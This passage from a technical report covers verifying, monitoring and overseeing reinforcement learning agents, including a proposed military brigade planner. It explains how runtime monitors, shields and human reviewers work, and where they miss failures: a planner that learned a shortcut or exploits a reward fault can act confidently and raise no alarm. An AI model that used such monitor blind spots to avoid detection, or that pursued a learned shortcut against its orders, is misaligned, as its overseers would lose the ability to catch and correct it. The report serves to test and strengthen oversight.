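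A simple example shows how the sets can become too large. A vehicle starts within 1 metre of the centre of a lane. When it is $x$ metres from the centre, the policy outputs $u = x$ and the next position is $x - 0.5u$, so the vehicle halves its distance from the centre at every step. But if the analysis treats $x$ and $u$ as independent, each ranging from −1 to 1, the calculated range for the next position is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the vehicle is within a millimetre of the centre, while the calculated range extends almost 58 metres to either side. Practical tools reduce this error by recording how each quantity depends on the starting state, but some error remains and can build up over an episode.

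Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four such tools on 12 control problems. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. One problem, VerticalCAS, uses a network related to the ACAS Xu networks that advises a pilot once a second to climb, descend or do neither. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds.

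The pilot can follow the advice more or less vigorously. An instruction to climb, for example, allows an acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity. Two tools analysed a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted range and one who always makes the least favourable choice, and their results all matched.

| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle response | Least favourable response |
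|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same network is safe with one pilot but unsafe with another. A proof about an advisory agent therefore needs an assumption about how people carry out its advice. For a brigade planner, that assumption would cover how late a company might set off and how far it might stray from its route.

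Longer or more complicated episodes are hard to verify even when the network is small. In one problem, a controller must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, making 500 decisions. The tool CORA proved that the controller would succeed only after the researchers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set. In another problem, an agent trained by reinforcement learning must dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that depends on distance. Simulated runs looked safe, but neither of the two tools with reported results could prove that the agent would obey the limit from the full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the complicated form of the speed limit.

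Developers can make a policy easier to verify by changing how they train it. In a task where a robot must steer around an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only about 2 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of possible states instead of single points.

### An underwater vehicle and its likely starting points

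A proof for one set of starting states does not show how reliable an agent will be across all the conditions it meets. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues addressed this with a two-level method and tried it on an underwater vehicle that had learned to dock itself. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped fund the work.

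At the local level, the method divides the possible starting states into small regions and runs a reachability analysis from each. This allows for sensor errors, because the analysis covers every true state close to the observed one. At the global level, it weights each region by how often the vehicle starts there:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{i} w_i\,(1 - s_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of missions that start in region $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the analysis proves that region safe and 0 otherwise. If three regions account for 70, 25 and 5 per cent of missions, and the analysis proves only the first two safe, the estimated failure rate is 5 per cent. The true rate may be lower, because loose bounds can prevent the analysis from proving that a safe region is safe.

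The researchers estimated the weights from 500 starting positions in a real water tank. As expected, the method gave a more pessimistic result than testing individual points. They judged the vehicle's reliability "not very high", mainly because its training did not account for safety and rewarded the most direct route to the dock.

The bounds from the existing reachability tool, POLAR, became too loose after 50 steps, and its calculated set eventually covered both safe and unsafe areas. The researchers tightened the bounds by treating ReLU units exactly when they were certain to be on or off, and approximating only the rest. To compare the two versions over a longer run, they still had to reset the range of states at every step.

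The final figure is an estimate, even though it relies on proofs, because the weights describe starts in one tank. A military planner does not have 500 comparable battles from which to estimate such weights.

### Probabilistic model checking

Many requirements allow a small chance of failure, which a probabilistic model checker can compute. It takes a finite set of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and a question written in formal logic, such as "what is the chance of a crash within 100 steps?", and returns the exact answer for that model. A neural policy acting in a continuous world can encounter far too many states for this, so researchers must first build a smaller, abstract model.

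In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang built a model from recorded runs of a wheeled robot. They grouped situations by the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle into one state of negligible risk, three of increasing risk and one for a crash. They then counted how often the robot moved from each state to each of the others. The checker could calculate how quickly the robot recovered from danger as well as how often it crashed. They found that some of these qualities conflicted with one another, and that standard training did not improve them.

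A weakness of this approach is that its result can depend on very few recorded crashes. Suppose that of 100 recorded moves from the riskiest state, 70 returned to safety, 29 stayed and one ended in a crash. The chance $q$ of crashing before reaching safety satisfies $q = 0.29q + 0.01$, so $q$ is about 1.4 per cent. Without that one crash in the recordings, the checker would have returned exactly zero. The model also assumes that only the current state matters, so it treats a robot heading towards a wall the same as one moving away from it at the same distance.

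Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived the abstract model from the network itself. The method uses branch-and-bound to divide the possible situations into regions, splitting any region where the network's choice of action is still uncertain. The model checker then calculates an upper limit on the chance of failure from each region. This limit covers behaviour that never appeared in a test, unlike an estimate from recorded runs, as long as the environment model has the right probabilities for events such as actuator failures.

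The drawback is that the model can grow very quickly. Bacci tested the method on small problems, such as balancing a pendulum or a pole on a cart. One refinement checks whether each newly calculated region lies inside an earlier one. If every new region does, the analysis has covered all future steps and can stop, however long the episode lasts.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Certificates avoid following an episode step by step. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that separates the states an agent can reach from the unsafe ones. If $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under the policy, $B$ must meet three conditions:

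- $B(s) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- Whenever $B(s) \le 0$, $B(s') \le 0$ as well.

The agent starts on the safe side and no step can take it across the boundary, so it stays safe for any number of steps. For the vehicle that halves its distance from the centre of the lane, suppose that anything beyond one metre is unsafe. Then $B(x) = |x| - 1$ works, because half of any distance up to one metre is still within one metre. This check proves that the vehicle stays safe for any number of steps, which the crude interval calculation could not prove even for one step.

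A barrier shows that an agent avoids danger, but a vehicle that never moved would satisfy it too. A Lyapunov function $V$ shows that the agent makes progress toward its goal, because $V$ is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the lane example, $V(x) = x^2$ falls by three quarters at each step.

For complicated systems, designers train a neural network to act as the certificate and combine it with the policy and the equations of motion into one larger network. A verifier then has to show that the certificate's conditions hold over the whole region of interest, whereas Subramanian and colleagues' certificates, described earlier, are based on counting violations in test runs. Of the 12 certificates in the 2026 competition, six held and six had counterexamples, which designers can use in further training.

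Finding a valid certificate is the difficult part, and failing to find one does not show that the policy is unsafe. The competition's examples have at most six state variables. The quadrotor benchmark also replaces the aircraft's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proof applies to the network, not to the equations themselves. Random events make the conditions harder to meet, because a barrier would have to hold after every possible outcome, including an unlucky artillery hit.

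### Verifying a simpler policy instead

Another approach is to train a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to copy the network's choices. Each path through the tree ends in one action for a simple range of inputs, so a property of a single decision can be checked by examining the relevant paths. Officers can also read a small tree. The resilience of the tree-based SCoBots agents in altered Atari games shows that a simpler policy is not always more fragile.

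The proof's value depends on which policy the developers deploy. If they deploy the tree, the proof applies directly, but the tree may perform worse than the network it copied, and testers have to evaluate it as a new agent. If they deploy the network, the proof covers only the unused tree. A tree that matches the network on 99.9 per cent of decisions would still differ from it at least once in about 26 per cent of 300-decision battles, assuming disagreements are independent. Disagreements may also cluster in the unusual situations that worry testers most.

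A verifier can close this gap by proving that the network always stays within a fixed margin of the simpler policy. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this by comparing a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear formulas. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving that the network stayed within the margin in 59 cases and finding a counterexample in the other. Engineers can then analyse the formulas, with the margin added as an error, and their conclusions apply to the network wherever the proofs hold. This works well with the benchmark's four inputs, but a planner like the Army's, with 481 inputs, might need an enormous number of formulas.

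Extracting a decision tree from a policy that commands a brigade also does not remove the hardest part of a whole-episode proof, which is modeling the battle.

### Writing and proving requirements for a brigade planner

The reachability tools described above need explicit equations instead of a simulation program like OpSim. A team could write a simplified model of the battle, but a proof would hold only for that model. The proof would also have to cover the enemy's choices. In VerticalCAS, the other aircraft is assumed to fly straight and level, which is not a safe assumption about an opponent. If each of Red's 13 units can stay put or move in one of eight directions, Red has about 2.5 trillion combinations of moves in a single step.

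Some requirements are also difficult to express as formulas.

| Requirement | Can staff write it as a formula? | What a proof would need |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors in supply reports never change the order | Yes, once they define "small" | The network |
| The planner never proposes fire into a listed protected area | Yes | The network, with target locations in its inputs or outputs |
| Blue keeps at least half its strength | Yes | The network, a battle model and limits on Red's actions |
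| The plan is sound and follows the commander's intent | Only in part | An agreed definition, which does not exist |

Proofs for the first two rows are the most realistic goal, but the input set still has to be chosen carefully. A proof that covers only reports from Tiger Claw leaves out other operations. A proof over every combination of 481 numbers may fail because of impossible situations, such as a destroyed company with full supplies.

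Rounding is a smaller problem. Most verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues found that a borderline counterexample can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. Developers can guard against this by requiring a margin. The bound of 0.05 in the "hold" example is far larger than any likely rounding error, but a bound of 0.0000001 might not be.

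A list of prohibitions cannot fully express the last row of the table. As Dong, Zhao and Huang point out, a vehicle that drives in circles is safe but unacceptable, and a planner that never orders an attack would satisfy most safety rules. Staff can add requirements for progress, such as reaching the objective by a deadline, but proving that a policy meets them again requires a battle model. For a rule about a single action, designers can instead add a filter that blocks forbidden actions during use and verify the filter, which is usually much simpler than the network.

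## Runtime monitors and fallback controls

Several safeguards can operate alongside a deployed agent, including a filter that blocks forbidden actions. Zolfagharian argues that tests before deployment cannot cover every situation an agent will meet, so a runtime monitor must also check the agent's behaviour.

Developers have to evaluate a monitor before deployment. Headquarters staff need to know what share of failures it catches, how often it raises false alarms, and how much time its warnings leave them to act. A monitor with unknown error rates could do harm if staff check plans less carefully because they expect a warning.

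### From signal to response

A monitor computes a score from the episode so far and triggers a response when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, defines the detection time as

$$T_\delta = \min\{t : s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of observations and actions up to step $t$, $s$ is the score and $\delta$ is the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes in which the score passes $\delta$ at any step. The warning time is the interval between $T_\delta$ and the failure. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings and more false alarms.

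Tests should cover the response as well as the alarm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classes detection as diagnosis rather than protection unless a response is available in time. It recommends testing with delayed alerts, disabled monitors and missing backup controllers. For a brigade planner, testers could raise the alarm after units have set off and see whether staff can still recall them.

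### What the score can measure

The simplest scores measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One of the oldest is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the observation, $\mu$ is the average observation in normal episodes, and $\Sigma$ describes how the values vary together. If a company's fuel and ammunition usually fall together, a company with full fuel tanks and no ammunition gets a high score, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

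A second type of score uses an ensemble, several networks trained on the same data from different seeds. The networks tend to agree where training data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere. A third type measures the prediction errors of a dynamics model, a world model that predicts one step ahead. Large errors suggest that the environment no longer behaves as it did in training. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) takes this approach, assuming that the policy is also unreliable wherever the model predicts poorly, because both learned from the same data.

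A monitor that treats unfamiliar inputs as a sign of failure will sometimes be wrong, since a good plan can still work when the ground is unexpectedly muddy. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared fourteen uncertainty measures on prediction tasks outside reinforcement learning. The measures that best detected unfamiliar inputs were largely not the ones that best identified avoidable errors. A failure predictor avoids this mismatch by learning directly from episodes labelled as successes or failures, but it needs examples of failure.

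### The 2020 video-streaming study

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) was an early test of the full chain from monitor to fallback, using programs that choose the picture quality for each few seconds of an online video. A deep reinforcement learning agent called Pensieve beat a simple rule when network conditions resembled its training data. When conditions differed, it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

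The researchers added a monitor that switched to the simple rule when uncertainty persisted for several steps. They tested three signals of uncertainty: unfamiliar network speeds, disagreement among five separately trained agents, and disagreement among five neural networks that estimated one agent's future reward. They set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well in familiar conditions, then compared them on 30 mismatched pairs of training and test conditions.

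Every version had a better average, median and worst result than Pensieve alone. The agent ensemble was by far the weakest, with a lower average than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained agents learn different good policies and so disagree even in familiar conditions, which forced the threshold too high. The same variation between training runs would affect an ensemble of planners, whose disagreement over two sound routes could be mistaken for a sign of danger.

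The unfamiliarity detector had the best average and worst-case results, and took under eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each agent in the ensemble. In familiar conditions, however, all the monitored versions did worse than Pensieve alone, but better than the simple rule.

### SMARLA

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, introduced a failure predictor that groups situations by the agent's value estimates, as the search program STARLA does. It works as follows:

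1. Run the trained agent from many starting situations and label each episode safe or unsafe.
2. Group similar situations into abstract states. Two situations $s_1$ and $s_2$ belong together if, for every action $a$, $\lceil Q(s_1,a)/d \rceil = \lceil Q(s_2,a)/d \rceil$, where $Q$ is the estimated return, $d$ sets how coarse the groups are, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Record which abstract states each episode visits, and train a random forest to predict from this record whether the episode will be unsafe.
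4. During use, update the record at every step and raise an alarm when the predicted probability reaches a threshold, here 50 per cent.

For example, with $d = 0.2$, a situation with value estimates of 0.51 and 0.78 for two actions is in the same group as one with estimates of 0.58 and 0.70, because dividing each estimate by $d$ and rounding up gives 3 and 4 for both situations. In a highway-driving task, this grouping reduced 115,730 recorded situations to 136 abstract states.

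The decision trees in the forest give slightly different predictions, from which SMARLA calculates a confidence interval. The alarm can depend on the upper end of the interval, the average or the lower end. The table shows results from 1,000 test episodes per task using the upper end, which the researchers preferred because it usually warned earliest.

| Task | Violations caught | False alarms | Average steps left after alarm | Fewest steps left |
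|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |

Using the lower end removed all 11 false alarms on the pole task, but the shortest warning fell from 67 steps to 8.

Of SMARLA's test environments, highway driving is the most like a battle, because other vehicles move independently and the agent sees only those nearby. SMARLA missed about a third of the collisions there, and more than half of its alarms were false. The reported precision is over 96 per cent despite these errors because it is an average weighted by the numbers of safe and unsafe episodes, and 94 per cent of the episodes were safe. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode run to its end, so they measured how early the warnings came but did not test whether braking would have prevented the crashes.

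SMARLA would need changes before it could monitor the Army's "AI associate". It requires a value estimate for every action, whereas the critic in actor-critic training usually estimates only the value of the situation. The experiments also left out any abstract state missing from the predictor's training data. A brigade team could add a detector for unfamiliar situations to cover those cases.

### Detector benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

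Newer studies compare many detectors under the same conditions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. It trained each detector on 30 normal flights, then introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through an episode, with 20 episodes per fault.

They measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a score from a faulty flight exceeds one from the same part of a normal flight. Guessing gives 0.5. For each of six of the faults, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps. The delay uses each detector's preset threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

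| Fault | Best-ranking detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Statistics of recent steps | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine control | Rarity of the observation | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movement exaggerated | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| The same, growing gradually | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Late observations | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
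| Only the main engine's effect exaggerated | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The dynamics model had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors (0.874) but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average. Its threshold was the largest error on a set of normal flights, and few faults exceeded it quickly. The detector based on recent statistics had nearly as high an AUROC (0.839) and took only 49 steps.

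Late observations are a routine problem for a command post. They are hard to detect because each one is a genuine earlier reading, so the individual values look normal even though the sequence is wrong. Mittag and colleagues delayed the observations in recordings of finished flights, so their result does not show how an agent would behave if late reports misled it during a flight.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 has produced detectors that perform better or need less computation. *DEEDEE* (2025) reports that a detector using only two statistics matched or beat more elaborate ones on standard tests. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments. Its own method, which compares how likely each state transition is forwards and in reverse, reached an average AUROC of 0.958 and clearly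 beat the dynamics-model detector. According to the paper, its weaker pilot test would have made the benefit of taking actions into account look ten times as large.

Time within an episode is a common cause of such inflated results. In the spacecraft tests, one detector scored 0.901 against earlier steps but 0.539 against the same part of normal flights. Its output rose towards the end of every flight, faulty or not.

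*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple clock can outscore a published robot failure monitor. In one task, the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 0.971, against 0.712 for the monitor. Successful episodes stopped early while failures ran to the time limit, so any alarm set late enough caught mostly failures. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that episode length alone perfectly separated successes from failures in one of its robot tests.

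A wargame that stops when Blue wins would create the same illusion. Testers can avoid it by comparing only battles that are still running at a given hour, as Li and colleagues recommend. The published monitor did no better than chance on the task above when judged this way.

Error rates can also change after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a robot monitor that keeps learning during use. The monitor raised false alarms in about 8 to 9 per cent of successful episodes in most tests, but in 19 to 37 per cent when conditions drifted in several ways at once. An enemy offensive would probably change several conditions at once, just when staff most needed a reliable alarm.

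### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agent fails in 1 per cent of battles, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful battles. In 10,000 battles there are 100 failures, of which it catches 95. It also raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are real. In general,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f(1-p)}$$

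where $p$ is the failure rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. With the same monitor, 68 per cent of alarms are real if the agent fails in a tenth of battles, but fewer than 2 per cent if it fails in one in a thousand. Improving an agent therefore makes each alarm less believable. For half the alarms to be real at a failure rate of 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 per cent. SMARLA's highway results came from an agent that crashed in 6 per cent of episodes. At the same error rates, only about 12 per cent of its alarms would be real for an agent that crashed in 1 per cent.

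Testers must also distinguish the false-alarm rate per decision from the share of battles with a false alarm. A monitor with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of 300 decisions would raise at least one in 95 per cent of trouble-free battles, if the errors were independent. Limiting false alarms to 5 per cent of those battles would require a rate of about one in 5,800 decisions. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which somewhat reduces the share of battles affected. Waiting for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm also helps.

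Whether 16 per cent is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. It may be acceptable if the alarm prompts an officer to spend two minutes checking the plan. If the alarm cancels the plan, it causes about five unnecessary cancellations for each failure it catches, so the policy is worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing a failure is more than five times the harm of losing a good plan.

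Too many false alarms can also lead operators to disable a monitor. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe research on Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. One pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They used the results to set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, later than an alert pilot would.

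A brigade cannot copy this solution directly. An F-16 can recover within seconds, so its monitor can trigger only when a crash is nearly certain. Turning an armour company around takes much longer, so a useful alarm has to come earlier and will be false more often.

Measuring the detection rate also takes many runs, because only failures count towards it. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 battles would yield about 100 failures. If the monitor caught 95 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 89 to 98 per cent. Guided searches can find more failures, but not a representative sample of them.

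### Shields and runtime assurance

Runtime assurance systems can correct an agent's actions without waiting for a person. The classic design, Simplex, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable backup, and switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. Auto GCAS uses this design with a human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

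The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle at speed $v$, at distance $x$, with maximum braking $a$. It can stop in time only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le x$$

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but a crash is already inevitable. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "safe set" for the states from which the controller can always avoid a violation. When a system is too complicated to calculate this set in advance, the assurance program can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and switch to it while it still works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace an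 advance proof that the backup controller is safe.

Shields apply a similar idea to agents that choose among discrete actions. Designers model the environment and calculate the risk of each action in each state. The shield then replaces actions that are too risky with permitted ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a grid world with slippery ground beside lava. The agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while the shielded agent had few safety violations.

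When no failure is acceptable, a shield can guarantee safety without restricting any safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is impossible once the requirement allows some risk. For example, suppose a convoy may be lost in at most 5 per cent of missions, wet and dry weather are equally likely, and a shortcut carries a 10 per cent risk of loss in either. An agent meets the limit if it takes the shortcut only in dry weather or only in wet weather. A shield that permits both policies must allow the shortcut in all weather, so it also permits an agent that always takes the shortcut and exceeds the limit.

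A shield has data only on today's weather, so it cannot distinguish between the agents. To guarantee the limit, it must restrict the shortcut in at least one kind of weather, so it will interfere with an agent that was already safe. Assessing each action separately doesn't solve the problem, because small risks add up over an episode. Heck and colleagues therefore designed shields that keep track of earlier choices.

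These guarantees hold only within the shield's model. A shield can reliably block fire into a listed protected area because it only has to compare the target with a map. A shield against encirclement would need a model of how the enemy moves.

### Fallbacks for advice

A planner gives its output to people, so a fallback has to change what they receive. The system can withhold the plan, show it with a warning, or offer a standard plan instead.

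Withholding a plan makes sense when it clearly breaks a rule. The system should tell the staff that it has rejected a plan and why, or they may waste time waiting for one. The staff also need to be able to plan without the system, which is hardest in the fast-moving situations where RAND's researchers thought reinforcement learning would be most useful.

A warning suits less certain signals, such as an unfamiliar observation, and is more useful if it names the cause. An officer can check a warning that the agent was never trained against armour north of the river, but can do little with an uncertainty score of 0.83.

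Offering a standard plan is the closest equivalent to the switch in the video-streaming study. OpSim's rule-based commander could supply one. Testers should try the plan in the situations that set off the alarm, because one that works well in ordinary battles may also fail there.

Reverting to the standard plan becomes harder once an operation has begun. If an armour company is already on the northern route, a standard plan that needs it in the south may be worse than continuing. The staff could use the runtime assurance method of simulating the standard plan from the units' current positions at each decision point to find the last moment when it still works. OpSim is fast enough to repeat this hundreds of times, but the result would depend on the simulated terrain and assumed enemy behaviour.

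### Confident errors in familiar situations

Some failures produce no warning signal. If a planner has learned to cross the river whatever its orders, and it is now ordered to hold the near bank, each observation may look ordinary. An ensemble trained on the same scenarios will probably have learned the same shortcut and agree on crossing, and the dynamics model will predict the crossing accurately. A failure predictor would flag the mistake only if its training examples included similar ones. KataGo's defeats showed that an agent's own confidence is little help either.

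Faults in the reward are just as hard to detect, because a sacrifice that the reward favours goes as the value estimates predict. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that learned components can share design faults, so adding another may not help. It proposes combining different kinds of algorithm or sensor. For a planner, a short program could compare each unit's destination with the written order. It would not use the agent's network or training data, so it would not inherit the shortcut.

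Testers can look for such blind spots by planting faults. For example, they could train an agent to cross the river every time, then move the objective to the near bank and record which monitors respond. If none does, the team needs a new rule or a human check for that kind of error. Testers should repeat these tests after any update, because a threshold set for one network may be wrong for the next. *Towards Safe World Models* treats the model, the monitor's thresholds and the backup controller as a single versioned system.

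## How people review and rely on an agent's advice

When a planner makes a confident mistake that no monitor detects, the officers who read its plan have the last chance to catch it. They can also wrongly reject a good plan. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on that judgment. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

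To measure reliance, researchers ask a person to decide alone, show the advice, and let the person decide again.

| First decision | Advice | Person's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Under-reliance |

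*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first decision already matches the agent's advice, their final answer can't show whether they relied on the advice. To learn how its staff use an agent, a headquarters therefore has to record their own plan before they see the agent's.

### Why novel plans are hard to judge

Officers usually judge a plan by comparing it with doctrine and with what they would do themselves. A reinforcement learning planner is attractive mainly because it may propose something they would not do, like the Army agent's northern route. A surprising route may be a real discovery or may exploit a flaw in the simulator's map, and officers can't always tell which from the written plan.

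Outcomes seldom show whether an agent's advice was good. A sound plan can fail through bad luck, and a rejected plan is never tried, so under-reliance is hard to detect. Several different plans may also be good enough. Reviewers can more reliably judge the smaller claims within a plan, such as whether tanks can cross a particular slope or whether a company can arrive by the third hour.

### After-action reviews for AI

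The US Army devised the after-action review to assess soldiers' training. A facilitator takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapted the review for AI agents and tested it with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken an AI class.

The participants watched a reinforcement learning agent lose a simplified StarCraft II game, in which each side buys troops that fight along two lanes. The replay paused at two decisions, and participants had 10 to 40 minutes to look for faults in each. Everyone saw the same diagram of the agent's search through possible moves, which showed five candidate actions, the situations the agent predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning.

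The 33 people in the review group had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They then worked through the diagram one row at a time, answered the same questions about every problem they marked, and could label each problem. The other 32 people answered fewer questions and could move around the diagram as they liked.

Each diagram contained five faults. The researchers took them from the agent's real errors and exaggerated some that people in pilot sessions had rarely noticed. In one fault, the agent predicted two new troops from a building that could produce only one per round. In another, it predicted almost certain defeat after a move nearly identical to one it rated an almost certain win.

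| Average per participant | With the review method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

More people in the review group found each of the ten faults. The paper describes them as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of faults found was about three times as high. The review group also spent longer on the task, which may account for some of the gain.

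Even with the method, participants missed more than three quarters of the faults. If each reviewer had an independent 23 per cent chance of spotting a fault, a team would need nine reviewers for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Without the method, it would need 28. Real teams would probably do worse, because people tend to miss the same subtle errors.

A careful person could also confirm these faults, because they broke the game's rules or contradicted the agent's other predictions. A poor strategy that breaks no rule may be harder to find. The Army's "AI associate" has no search diagram to inspect because its network maps observations directly to actions, so its reviewers would have to work from recordings of simulated battles.

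Specialists have used similar diagrams to find an agent's errors. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five people who had built a strategy-game agent or its software examined games it had lost. In one position, the agent estimated a 100% chance of winning for each of its 22 leading actions. The study links such errors to positions where the agent's bases were close to destruction, which the agent rarely encountered late in training because by then it usually won.

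*Beyond Value* (2022) let AI researchers write rules about an agent's predictions and search for violations, and they found previously unknown flaws. A rule for a planner might be that destroyed units never reappear. Writing such rules is a good use of a reviewer's time because a program can apply them to every later battle.

### Automation bias and its opposite

In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the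 paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the system's output under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated security task in which they had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was highest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short familiarisation course could therefore increase automation bias if it covers only what the system can do.

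Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the first survey. Each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, adjusted for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task. The cadets still did much better, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether their training was the reason.

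The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because the cadets' percentage seems to count those who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. It is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 easier rounds in which 236 cadets would be expected to receive AI advice.

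Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). In this experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust, which is fair only as a description of the cadets' reasoning. Officers who hear that an agent has passed thousands of simulated battles may likewise trust it in conditions that those battles never covered.

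The cadets' result is less reassuring for planning for two further reasons. First, the analysis of bias left out the harder rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could check the advice by eye. Reviewing a novel battle plan is more like those rounds. Second, Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality, so people may check an agent's advice less carefully as the agent improves.

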